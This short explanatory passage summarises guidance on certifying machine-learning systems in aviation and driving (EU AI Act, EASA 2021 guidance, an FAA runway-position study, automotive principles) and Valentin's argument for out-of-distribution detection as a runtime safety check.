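Most of the EU's AI Act does not apply directly to aircraft and road vehicles, which have their own safety laws. But when the Commission adopts new aviation rules, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those for oversight and robustness.

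Valentin summarises several earlier documents. The four main parts of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2021 guidance for AI that assists people were an analysis of trustworthiness, assurance of the learning process and data, explainability, and reduction of safety risks. A 2022 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration examined a network that estimates an aircraft's position relative to a runway, along with the uncertainty of the estimate. In 2019, eleven automotive companies published twelve principles for automated driving, which included defining and verifying the operational design domain (the conditions in which a vehicle is designed to drive itself) and letting the vehicle hand control back to the driver.

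Valentin does not list OOD detection among the main parts or principles of these documents. The operational design domain has a similar purpose, but it describes conditions such as weather and road type, while an OOD score depends on the input to the network. A car on a dry motorway in daylight may be within its design domain and still meet an object that was absent from its network's training data. An OOD detector might flag the object, which a check of the domain would miss. Valentin argued that OOD detection should be one of several checks that run while a certified system operates, and noted in 2022 that almost no certification processes existed for deep learning in safety-critical uses.
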